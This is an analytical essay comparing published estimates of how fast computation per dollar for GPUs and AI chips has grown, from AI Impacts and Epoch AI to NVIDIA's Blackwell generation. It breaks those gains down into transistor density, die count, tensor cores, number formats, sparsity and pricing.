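In 2017 AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, checked whether computing was still getting cheaper at its historical rate. It collected peak FP32 speeds and recommended launch prices for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors, mostly from Wikipedia, and tracked the cheapest computation on sale over time. By this measure, FLOP/s per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years (doubling every 3.0 to 4.8 years), compared with tenfold every four years (doubling every 1.2 years) over the previous quarter-century.

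A second dataset showed a similar rate of growth. Passmark, a benchmarking company, publishes lists of the GPUs with the best test scores per dollar at current prices. AI Impacts recovered old versions of these lists and took the 95th percentile of the top 50, because the cheapest entries looked like errors. By this measure, performance per dollar doubled every 3.7 years. Because these figures use tested speed and current prices, the slow rate can't be an artefact of using peak speeds or launch prices.

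The comparison with earlier decades is weaker. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) draws the older rate from several series, most of which count instructions per second on ordinary processors. Within the GPU data, progress didn't slow between 2011 and 2017, so the slowdown either came earlier or partly reflects the change of measure. AI Impacts also warned that any remaining mistakes in its work probably favoured results it found believable, because it had found many mistakes only when they produced unbelievable results.

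### Epoch's 470 GPUs

Five years later, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, merged two datasets into one of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It used FP32 speeds again, but fitted a trend line to all the GPUs instead of only the cheapest. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72.

Epoch also fitted a trend to the 57 GPUs that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in their release month, and found a doubling time of 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52). This subset is the closest match to what AI Impacts measured, and its doubling time is close to the fast end of the AI Impacts range. Much of the apparent conflict between the 2017 and 2022 results therefore comes from comparing the best-value GPUs with all GPUs.

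Computation per dollar doubled every 2.07 years among 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train notable machine-learning models, with an interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch suspected that this faster rate partly reflected buying habits. The older GPUs were average value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best. If laboratories move from average chips to the best ones, the computation they get per dollar rises faster than the hardware improves. Epoch settled on an underlying doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered anything below two years or above three implausible.

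Number format made little difference to the growth rate in this dataset. Computation per dollar doubled every 2.3 years for the 91 GPUs with both a price and an FP16 speed, though with a wide interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years. A 2019 analysis for AI Impacts by Asya Bergal had found a large difference, with doubling times of 4.4 years in FP32, 3.0 in FP16 and 1.8 in FP16 for operations that combine a multiplication and an addition. Epoch thought the last figure unreliable because it was based on nine data points.

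### A bend in 2015

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, a paper from Cambridge's Bennett Institute, the economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) fitted a trend line to Epoch's data on 470 GPUs and allowed its slope to change in 2015. They chose that year to divide their whole study into periods of similar length, not on the basis of the data.

They report that the cost of GPU computation fell by 0.142 powers of ten a year before 2015 and 0.081 after, which they write as 14.2% and 8.1%. Before 2015, computation per dollar therefore doubled every 2.1 years (0.301 ÷ 0.142), and the price fell 28% a year. After 2015, it doubled every 3.7 years, and the price fell 17% a year. The difference is statistically significant, so Epoch's single doubling time of 2.46 years averages a faster period and a slower one.

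Some of this slowdown may come from measuring speed in FP32. From 2017, NVIDIA devoted part of each chip to tensor cores, units that multiply blocks of numbers at once. Epoch counts their speed separately, so a chip could provide much more AI computation per dollar while its ordinary FP32 speed rose slowly.

Coyle and Hampton mainly set out to extend a long-run series by the economist William Nordhaus, which begins with calculation by hand. They measured the performance of ordinary processors (CPUs) with SPEC benchmarks, which time real programs, and used prices in 2021 dollars. Computation per dollar doubled every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015, and every 21 years from 2015 to 2022.

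The apparent complete stall in the last figure depends heavily on one of the four benchmarks. That benchmark tests how fast a processor finishes a single task with fractional numbers, and on it the cost of computation rose by about 15% a year after 2015. The other three benchmarks average out to a doubling time of 7.7 years. This is still a severe slowdown, and it came while GPUs were taking over the most demanding work.

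An index of all computing has to weight the two kinds of chip, but Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much people used each, so they tried three sets of weights. If GPUs grew to 5% of computing by the end of the period, the combined doubling time for computation per dollar after 2015 was about 16 years. If they grew to 50%, it was 3.6 years. Weights based on the Top500 list of supercomputers gave 5.1 years. The choice of weights alone thus changed the estimated doubling time by a factor of more than four.

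### Servers and supercomputers

GPUs for AI run inside servers, which also need processors, memory and networking. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, included these costs for leading datacenter hardware. According to Epoch AI, the method divides the price of a DGX, NVIDIA's eight-GPU server, by eight and adjusts for inflation. At 30% growth a year, performance per dollar doubles every 2.6 years.

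Computation per dollar has grown at almost the same rate for whole supercomputers. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Their computation per dollar therefore grew about 32% a year, doubling every 2.5 years.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, also gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, and says that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips continue the pattern. The same page gives a faster rate for two NVIDIA chips. The P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, but the H100 did 17 times as much computation per dollar, a doubling every 1.5 years. At six times the price, a 17-fold gain per dollar implies that the H100 was about 100 times as fast, which fits its 8-bit speed but not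 its ordinary 16-bit speed. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the gain is roughly half as large and the doubling time is 1.9 years.

### NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues focused on the chips that do most AI work. They collected data on 102 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to peak speed. They could find launch prices for only 68 of the GPUs. These prices ranged from $1,300 to $55,000 and were not adjusted for inflation.

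| Measure, per dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| FP16 with sparsity | 49.7% | 1.7 years |
| FP32 | 31.3% | 2.5 years |
| FP32 with sparsity | 39.6% | 2.1 years |
| Memory capacity | 9.0% | 8.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 9.2 years |

Sparsity lets the hardware skip zeros. It doubles peak speed, but only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, so figures that exclude it are more useful to most buyers. The FP16 growth rate of 40.8% a year happens to be close to Moore's doubling every two years, but it measures computation per dollar, not transistors per chip.

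Speed alone grew much faster than speed per dollar, by 62% a year in FP16 and 51% in FP32. Epoch's comparable figures were 36% in FP16 and 28% in FP32. Rahman reports the 36% figure in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*.

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Epoch's dataset had about 170 devices of many kinds, so rarely used chips influenced its trend as much as popular ones. Epoch also treated tensor cores as a separate series, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues switch to tensor-core speed as soon as a GPU has it because, they argue, tensor cores and ordinary units compete for the same silicon. Hardware support for FP16 in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017 together raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold. The FP32 series also jumps in 2020, when it switches to TF32, a tensor-core format less precise than true FP32.

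Buyers who train AI models get all of this benefit, but those who need high precision get none. For AI, pooling the two kinds of unit is the better choice. But adding tensor cores was a one-time change, and a trend line makes its effect look like steady progress over 18 years.

The estimates differ less when growth is measured per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP32 computation per dollar grew 31% a year, and Epoch finds 30%. For FP16, they find 41% and 30% respectively. The launch prices of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs rose 14.8% a year, which offset much of their gain in speed. The price of each year's fastest GPU rose faster, by 22.7% a year, so its FP16 speed per dollar grew only about 37.5% a year.

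Del Sozzo and colleagues also discuss work by Martin Baily and others, who found that the price of a given GPU speed fell by about 24% a year, which means speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. But Baily's group also reported that speeds rose 23% a year and prices fell 1%, which implies a doubling every 3.2 years. The group mixed laptop, desktop and datacenter GPUs and left out tensor cores, so it is unsurprising that their rate is slower than the rate for datacenter GPUs alone.

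### Weighting chips by spending

All the GPU trends so far weight chips equally, whether they sold a few thousand units or millions. In 2026 Epoch AI instead estimated how much computation the average dollar bought in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It combined sales and prices for 24 chips and adjusted spending to 2025 dollars. It measured speed in bit-operations, the number of operations per second times the bits in each number, so doubling the operations per second by halving the bits doesn't change a chip's measured speed.

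Computation per dollar grew 49% a year on a fitted trend, doubling every 1.7 years (90% interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Without adjusting for inflation, it grew 45% a year.

Recomputing the first and last quarters shows how much the fit matters. In the table, "value" is computation per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, and spending is in billions of dollars.

| Chips | Spending, Q1 2023 | Value | Spending, Q4 2025 | Value |
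|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.76 | 0.63 | – | – |
| NVIDIA H100/H200 | 1.83 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | – | – | 15.51 | 1.76 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | – | – | 32.03 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | – | – | 1.34 | 4.38 |
| Google TPU v6e | – | – | 1.63 | 5.88 |
| Other | 1.19 | 1.28 | 9.00 | 2.42 |
| Weighted average | 3.78 (total) | 0.92 | 60.12 (total) | 2.32 |

The average rose by a factor of 2.5 in 2.75 years, or a doubling every 2.05 years. The fitted trend is faster because it uses all twelve quarters, and growth was very uneven. The fitted line starts at about 0.71, well below the actual value of 0.92, and ends at 2.14.

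Other start and end dates give very different results from the same data:

| Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2025 | 2.54× | 2.05 years |
| Q2 2023 to Q4 2025 | 2.68× | 1.75 years |
| Q1 2023 to Q2 2024 | 1.06× | 14 years |
| Q2 2024 to Q4 2025 | 2.38× | 1.2 years |

Starting the measurement one quarter later shortens the doubling time by more than three months. Average computation per dollar was unusually high in early 2023 because nearly a third of spending went to "other" chips, probably in large part Google's TPUs. The average fell in the next quarter, when purchases of H100s surged.

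A single change of chip generation mainly explains why progress could have seemed almost stopped in mid-2024 and, looking back from the end of 2025, faster than ever. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, went from nothing in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% of spending at the end of 2025. By then most buyers had switched, and average computation per dollar rose by only 2.5% in the final quarter. It may stay nearly flat until the next generation sells in volume.

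Blackwell caused only part of the rise. The H100's value also went from 0.80 to 1.00, because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation made those dollars worth less. Export rules contributed too, through the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA designed for sale to China. The H20 offered about a third of the H100's computation per dollar but accounted for a tenth of all spending in the third quarter of 2024, so its disappearance by the end of 2025 raised the average without any chip improving.

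The result also depends on number format, even when computation is measured in bit-operations. Epoch's statement that the GB300 is about 200 times as fast as the P100 fits only the GB300's FP4 speed, which is unusually high relative to its FP8 speed. For a buyer who uses 8-bit numbers, the GB300's value would be about 1.5, the overall average about 1.9, and the doubling time about 2.6 years.

Epoch calculated its interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years by resampling the twelve quarters. Resampling can't show what would have happened if Blackwell had arrived a year later, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The data are consistent with both a recent acceleration and the two-year doubling that Del Sozzo and colleagues find since 2007.

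### The estimates side by side

| Study | Hardware | Price | Speed | Method | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | GPUs and Xeon Phi, to 2017 | launch | FP32 peak | cheapest hardware, read from a chart | 3.0–4.8 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | Passmark's best-value GPUs | current | benchmark | fit to 95th percentile | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | published | FP32 peak | fit to all GPUs | 2.46 |
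| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 machine-learning GPUs | published | FP32 peak | fit to subset | 2.07 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 best-value GPUs | published | FP32 peak | fit to subset | 2.95 |
| Coyle and Hampton | the same 470 GPUs | 2021 dollars | FP32 peak | fit with a bend in 2015 | 2.1, then 3.7 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2000–2022 | 2021 dollars | benchmarks | fit with bends in 2005 and 2015 | 1.5, 3.4, then 21 |
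| Rahman | leading datacenter GPUs | share of server, inflation-adjusted | peak | trend in leading hardware | 2.6 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | leading systems, to 2025 | hardware cost | peak | ratio of two trends | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 68 NVIDIA datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | launch, not inflation-adjusted | FP16 peak | fit to all GPUs | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | the same 68 GPUs | launch, not inflation-adjusted | FP32 peak | fit to all GPUs | 2.5 |
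| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | price paid or procurement cost, 2025 dollars | peak bit-operations | fit, weighted by spending | 1.7 |
| Recomputed from Epoch AI, 2026 | the same 24 chips | the same | the same | first and last quarters only | 2.05 |

According to most estimates covering a decade or more, computation per dollar for AI hardware doubles every 2.0 to 2.6 years. The slower estimates leave out tensor cores or follow only the best-value GPUs, and the fastest estimate covers a period of less than three years.

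### Whose price?

NVIDIA usually doesn't publish a price for its best datacenter GPUs. Large customers negotiate their own deals, so Del Sozzo and colleagues call the launch price more a theoretical notion than a published number. Epoch estimates what buyers paid from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders. Epoch's own figures for the H100 vary from $34,000 at release to $30,000 in 2023.

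A 13% error in one of the two end prices would change the measured annual growth rate by less than one percentage point over 18 years, but by more than four points over Epoch's 2.75 years.

Google's and Amazon's AI chips are harder to compare, because the companies design them for their own use and pay a manufacturing partner to supply them. Epoch counts what they pay that partner, but for NVIDIA's chips it counts the customer's price, which includes NVIDIA's much larger margin. This is why Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as NVIDIA's GB300. If Google sold the TPU v6e at a 60% gross margin, an outside buyer would pay 2.5 times the procurement cost and the advantage would disappear.

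Epoch's approach gives the right cost for each chip's owner. But the average can rise just because Google buys more of its own chips, even if hardware doesn't improve. For only the NVIDIA chips listed separately in the two quarters above, computation per dollar doubles every 1.8 years instead of 2.05, because this excludes the "other" chips, whose high value in early 2023 raised the starting point.

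Computation per dollar can grow faster or slower when measured with server prices instead of chip prices. Suppose a $10,000 chip is replaced by a $20,000 chip that is four times as fast, and each needs $10,000 of other server hardware. Computation per dollar doubles for the chip alone but rises 2.7-fold for the server, because the other hardware costs no more than before. If the price of networking rises faster than the price of the chip, computation per dollar can instead grow less for the server. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that chip prices leave out the substantial costs of servers, clusters and buildings.

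Adjusting for inflation raises measured growth because older chips' prices are higher in today's money. With average inflation of 2.5%, the FP16 rate of 40.8% a year in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data would become about 44%. Which price index to use is less obvious. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses US consumer prices, after some debate within its team, because they show what else the money could have bought. An index of computer prices would be a poor choice because it already includes the fall in computing prices that researchers want to measure.

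### Peak and achieved speed

NVIDIA calculates a chip's peak speed using a boost clock speed that, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, a GPU can sustain only briefly before it overheats. The gap between peak and actual speed affects the trend only if programs achieve a different fraction of the peak on newer chips, which can happen.

Memory is one reason growth in computation per dollar might slow. FP16 speed per dollar grew 41% a year, while memory bandwidth per dollar, the rate at which a dollar's worth of hardware can move data, grew only 8%. For programs that spend most of their time waiting for data, performance per dollar has therefore grown much less than 41% a year.

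However, the useful work a chip does can also grow faster than its peak speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch's measure of agent capacity includes memory and communication between chips. Each unit of peak speed therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. These figures are for total capacity, not capacity per dollar, but they suggest that peak FLOP/s has recently understated the gains for running AI agents.

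### Is the long-run trend faster than exponential?

Ordinary exponential growth has a constant doubling time. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised a chart of calculations per second per dollar since 1900 on which the doubling time shrinks. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this trend still holds. It adds one recent point, AMD's $270 RX 7600 graphics card, and fits a curve by eye. The curve gives a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023 and a roughly thousandfold improvement by 2030, compared with about tenfold from an ordinary exponential.

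The argument for this is that progress in each technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. Studies of a decade or two of GPUs cover only one such curve. Over a century, mechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and each successor arrived in time to keep the overall trend going. On this view, the 2.5-year figure reflects the late stage of one technology, and a forecaster should expect a new technology to replace it.

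The earlier history partly supports the claim. According to AI Impacts, computation per dollar grew little if at all before 1940, by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, and by around 80% a year after 1980. But the acceleration wasn't smooth, since growth in the 1960s and 1970s was below 30% a year.

The data since 2000 count against it. Growth of 80% a year is a doubling every 1.2 years, faster than any of the GPU trends above. A former chip designer commenting on the essay used a Wikipedia list of the cheapest hardware to measure how long each hundredfold improvement took. It took six years from 1997, nine from 2003 and eleven from 2012, which gives doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. AI Impacts considers that list dubious, but the better datasets also show doubling times getting longer since the 1990s.

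On a chart that covers so many powers of ten, one new data point can't show whether growth has slowed, because a chip with a tenth of the predicted value would still appear close to the line. AI Impacts argued similarly in 2017 that data good enough to show a 75-year trend may be too rough to judge the last five years.

The thousandfold forecast is also larger than the fitted doubling time implies. Doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives a factor of about 185. A factor of 1,000 would require an average doubling time of 0.7 years. Doubling every 0.93 years from mid-2023 to the end of 2025 would have raised computation per dollar 6.4-fold, but Epoch's weighted average rose only 2.7-fold. This comparison is inexact because Epoch tracks the hardware buyers chose, not the cheapest available.

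Other commenters raised physical limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The author replied that economies of scale and better manufacturing can lower prices even if chips stop improving. Another commenter argued that NVIDIA's high profit margins leave room for much lower prices, but cutting margins would be a one-time gain. The former chip designer notes that NVIDIA had revenue of $61 billion and direct costs of $17 billion in the year to January 2024. Selling at direct cost would have given buyers 3.6 times as much computation per dollar, which is less than two doublings, and left nothing to pay for research on the next chip.

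Growth in computation per dollar has not continued to accelerate up to now, though the GPU data don't rule out a new technology restarting faster growth.

### Memory and rental prices in 2026

Epoch AI's spending-weighted series ends in 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Since then, a memory shortage has put upward pressure on prices. The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory beside the processor. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch considers this memory perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. That December, a Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand the most significant in 25 years. Demand from AI had already raised memory prices for makers of phones, cars and games consoles.

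The pressure continued into 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that a current shortage is raising memory prices and could slow AI development. According to Epoch's November overview, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Neither source gives a percentage for the 2026 price increase.

How much a rise in memory prices lowers computation per dollar depends on the seller's margin. Suppose memory makes up half the production cost of a chip and the price of memory doubles. If production costs are 28% of the selling price, as NVIDIA's accounts for the year to January 2024 suggest, passing on the extra cost raises the chip's price by 14% and lowers computation per dollar by 12%. A company that gets its chips at close to production cost, as Google does, would pay about 50% more and get a third less computation per dollar. A memory shortage therefore narrows the advantage of making one's own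 chips.

Rental prices also include electricity, buildings and the cloud provider's profit, and they can change while the hardware stays the same. They normally fall as machines age. AI Impacts found that the hourly price of one type of Amazon server fell from $1.17 in April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017, on the same three-year terms. Coyle and Hampton found that British cloud prices fell most sharply around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market.

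A shortage can reverse this pattern, because customers who can't buy new chips compete to rent old ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicted in 2026 that scarce computing power would raise the price of access to the most capable AI models and push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper ones. This forecast is about AI services, so it's only indirect evidence about GPU rents that year.

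Google's prices in Epoch's data will also change for a reason unrelated to the shortage. Outside customers such as Anthropic began buying TPUs directly in 2026, and Epoch plans to count the prices they pay. Because those prices include a seller's margin, the measured computation per dollar of TPUs will probably drop even though the chips are the same.

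## Where the gains came from and how long they can last

Between 2020 and 2024, NVIDIA's best datacenter GPU became eight times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, but its transistor density did not quite double. The rest of the gain came from more silicon per GPU, designs that do more arithmetic per transistor, and higher clock speeds. NVIDIA can't repeat all of these steps, and some of them do little for computation per dollar.

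### Three generations at 16 bits

A chip's peak speed is the product of four quantities:

FLOP/s = (transistors per mm²) × (mm² of silicon) × (FLOP per transistor per clock cycle) × (clock cycles per second)

NVIDIA's A100 (2020) has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 mm², runs at 1.41 GHz and performs 312 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, according to the company. The H100 (2022) has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm². *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the H100's final clock speed as 1.83 GHz and its FP16 speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s. The B200 (2024) has 208 billion transistors and performs 5,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, according to NVIDIA. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) shows that the B200 does half as many operations per cycle in FP16, which means 2,500 trillion FLOP/s. All FLOP/s figures exclude sparsity.

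| Factor | A100 to H100 | H100 to B200 | A100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1.50× | 1.23× | 1.85× |
| Silicon area | 0.99× | 2.11× | 2.08× |
| FLOP per transistor per cycle | 1.66× | 0.93× | 1.54× |
| Clock speed | 1.30× | 1.04× | 1.35× |
| **FP16 speed** | 3.17× | 2.53× | 8.0× |
| Price, in 2025 dollars | 2.5× | 1.15× | 2.9× |
| **FP16 speed per dollar** | 1.27× | 2.2× | 2.8× |

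Epoch AI's estimates of computation per dollar imply prices of about $13,000 for the A100, $32,500 for the H100 in 2023, and $37,300 for each GPU in a GB200, which combines two B200s with an ordinary processor.

Two of the B200's factors are less certain. NVIDIA gives its area only as more than 1,600 mm², so the table assumes two dies of the largest printable size. If the true area is close to 1,600 mm², density rose 1.32-fold and area 1.97-fold. The clock speed assumes all 160 of the chip's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the repeated blocks that do the arithmetic, are switched on. NVIDIA sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 SMs switched on. If the same share is switched on in the B200, its clock must run about 13% faster than the H100's, and arithmetic per transistor fell by 14% instead of 7%.

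Three of the four factors improved substantially in the step to the H100. NVIDIA divides the same gain differently, into 22% more SMs, each twice as fast per cycle, and a clock about 1.3 times as fast, for a combined speedup of 3.2 times. It then doubles this for the new FP8 format to get "approximately 6x". NVIDIA also attributes part of the faster clock to the new manufacturing process, so the process contributed more than the 1.5-fold rise in density.

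### Two dies in one package

The B200 is 2.53 times as fast as the H100, mainly because it has two dies. Each die is only 1.26 times as fast as an H100, so doubling the dies accounts for about three quarters of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Each die has 30% more transistors than an H100 but does only about 21% more 16-bit operations per cycle.

A link that carries 10 terabytes per second joins the two dies, so software can treat them as one GPU. NVIDIA had put two GPUs on one board before, in products such as the K80, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the connection between them was relatively slow. Tirumala and Wong explain that NVIDIA still makes each die as large as it can before adding another because communication within a die is denser and faster and uses less energy than communication between dies.

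Adding a second die makes a GPU faster but doesn't make its computation cheaper, because twice the silicon costs about twice as much to produce. The B200's FP16 speed per square millimetre is only 1.2 times the H100's, but FP16 speed per dollar rose 2.2-fold. The rest of that gain came from lower prices, because buyers paid about $40 per square millimetre for the H100 in 2023 and about $22 for the GB200's GPUs. Even compared with the H100's lower 2025 price of $26,000, the price per square millimetre fell by about a third.

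Cheaper production can't explain this, since wafer prices were not falling and the newer GPU has more than twice as much memory. More likely, the H100 sold at a very high margin, and NVIDIA passed on part of the benefit of the second die instead of charging twice as much. Epoch's prices are estimates, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Most of the last generation's gain in FP16 speed per dollar therefore came from pricing, and such gains can continue only until the price approaches the cost of production.

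A single die has almost no room left to grow. The lithography field is 858 mm², only 4–5% larger than the A100 and H100 dies, and High-NA machines halve it. Adding silicon to a GPU now requires more dies per package, and the packages TSMC plans for 2027 and 2029 have room for several times today's area. But a GPU with four dies takes as much of the scarce wafer supply as two GPUs with two dies each. The larger GPU is useful mainly because its dies can exchange data faster.

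### Tensor cores

NVIDIA introduced the first tensor cores in 2017. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, each core multiplies two 4×4 blocks of numbers and adds a third block to the result in every clock cycle. This takes 64 multiplications, each followed by an addition. An ordinary unit does one multiplication and one addition per cycle.

Tensor cores save transistors and energy in two ways. First, they spread the overhead of fetching, decoding and scheduling each instruction over many operations. Second, they use each number several times after loading it. Multiplying two 4×4 blocks takes 64 multiplications on 32 input numbers, or two per number, while multiplying two 8×8 blocks takes 512 multiplications on 128 numbers, or four per number. NVIDIA has enlarged the blocks in later generations. In FP16, tensor cores are four times as fast as the ordinary units on the A100 and about eight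 times as fast on the H100.

This works for AI because most of a neural network's computation is multiplying large grids of numbers. Programs that rely on other kinds of computation get little or no benefit.

Ho and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much further this could go. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each FP16 operation it completes per cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800. If at least a third of the chip serves FP16 arithmetic, there is room in theory for perhaps a tenfold improvement. But the extra transistors hold data, move it and control the work, and a chip can't do without them. The B200 has at least 159,000 transistors per operation, more than the H100, so at 16 bits this source of gains stopped contributing in the latest full generation.

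### Fewer bits per number

Halving the number of bits used for each value usually doubles peak speed. It can cut the circuitry needed for multiplication by more than half, because the simplest multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. An 8-bit multiplier needs 64 such combinations, while a 4-bit multiplier needs 16. Shorter numbers also use less memory bandwidth.

Four-bit numbers are less accurate because four bits can represent at most 16 different values. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, reduces the loss of accuracy by giving each group of 16 numbers a shared eight-bit scale factor. A group of tiny numbers can then use finely spaced values, while another group uses coarser spacing. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 uses about 4.5 bits per number. This matches NVIDIA's statement that it cuts memory use about 1.8-fold compared with FP8, instead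 of twofold.

Tirumala and Wong report that a language model with 340 billion parameters scored 81.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, in both a 16-bit format and FP4, a 4-bit format. A smaller model scored 64.2 in the 16-bit format and 64.5 in FP4. These are the manufacturer's results on one test, and they apply to running a finished model. Training with so few bits is harder, though Ho and colleagues cite several proposals for 4-bit training.

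Going from 32 bits to four took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. If each halving doubles peak speed, as usual, those two would increase it fourfold. They would save less memory, because with the same scale factors, 1-bit numbers would take up 1.5 bits each, a third of what NVFP4 needs. A 1-bit number can have only two values, so many models would probably need more of them to work equally well, which would use up part of the gain.

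### What the GB300 added

NVIDIA's GB300 contains Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the successors to the B200. According to Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 provides 32% more computation per dollar than the GB200. All of this gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic.

| Per GPU | GB200 | GB300 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 208 billion | 208 billion | none |
| FP4, trillion FLOP/s | 10,000 | 15,000 | +50% |
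| FP8, trillion FLOP/s | 5,000 | 5,000 | none |
| Memory | 192 GB | 288 GB | +50% |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | none |
| Maximum power | 1,200 W | 1,400 W | +17% |
| Implied price | $37,300 | $42,300 | +13% |
| FP4 speed per dollar | – | – | +32% |
| FP8 speed per dollar | – | – | −12% |

A buyer who uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers gets 12% less arithmetic per dollar from the newer chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* appears to contradict this because its FP8 speed for the newer GPU, 10,000 trillion operations per second, is NVIDIA's figure with sparsity, while its figure for the older GPU excludes sparsity.

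NVIDIA made room for the extra FP4 speed by cutting hardware for other kinds of arithmetic. Tom's Hardware reports that speed in INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers, fell from 4,500 to 300 trillion operations per second. Speed in FP64, the 64-bit format that many scientific simulations need, fell too. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that FP64 speed on NVIDIA's top GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022, and that AMD's best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast in FP64 as NVIDIA's. Some of the progress for AI has therefore come from making the chips slower for other users. Such cuts can't continue indefinitely, since the INT8 hardware is already almost gone.

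The GB300 is a better chip than the FP8 comparison suggests, because peak FLOP/s doesn't include two of its improvements. It has 50% more memory, and it computes exponentials twice as fast. Language models use exponentials to work out how strongly each word in a text relates to the others. This step had become a bottleneck because the B200 sped up matrix arithmetic 2.5-fold but exponentials by only 11%.

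### Sparsity

Sparsity support, which lets the hardware skip zeros, doubled peak speed once, when the A100 introduced it. Further gains from sparsity would require models that stay accurate with even more zeros.

Blackwell Ultra suggests that sparsity is becoming less of a priority. Its FP4 speed without sparsity rose by half, but its speed with sparsity stayed at 20,000 trillion FLOP/s, so the advantage from sparsity fell from a factor of 2 to 1.33.

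### Huang's law at fixed precision

Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, is the claim that GPU performance for AI grows much faster than Moore's law would suggest. In a 2023 keynote, the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, presented a 1,000-fold gain in ten years, or a doubling every year. The slides, NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), run from the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second in FP32, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion in 8-bit formats with sparsity.

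Dally attributed a factor of about 16 to number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions such as those for tensor cores, and 2.5 to better manufacturing processes. Sparsity accounts for the remaining factor of two. Excluding number formats, the gain is about 63-fold, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Excluding sparsity as well, it is about 31-fold, or a doubling every two years.

The small factor that Dally's breakdown assigns to manufacturing understates its contribution. The H100 has 11 times as many transistors as the K20X's GK110 chip, which had 7.1 billion. Tensor cores and their supporting memory use many of the additional transistors, but the breakdown credits their speed to complex instructions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* repeats the conclusion that shrinking transistors had little impact, but it would be more accurate to say that smaller transistors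 made the new designs affordable.

The B200 reaches 20,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity, which extends Dally's series to a gain of about 5,000-fold in 12 years. That is five times the H100's speed, but a factor of two comes from the shorter number format and another factor of two from the second die. NVIDIA (2025) claims that Blackwell Ultra is four times as fast as Hopper per unit of area. This is roughly true if Blackwell Ultra's FP4 speed is compared with Hopper's FP8 speed, but in FP16 the gain per unit of area is 1.2 to 1.3 times.

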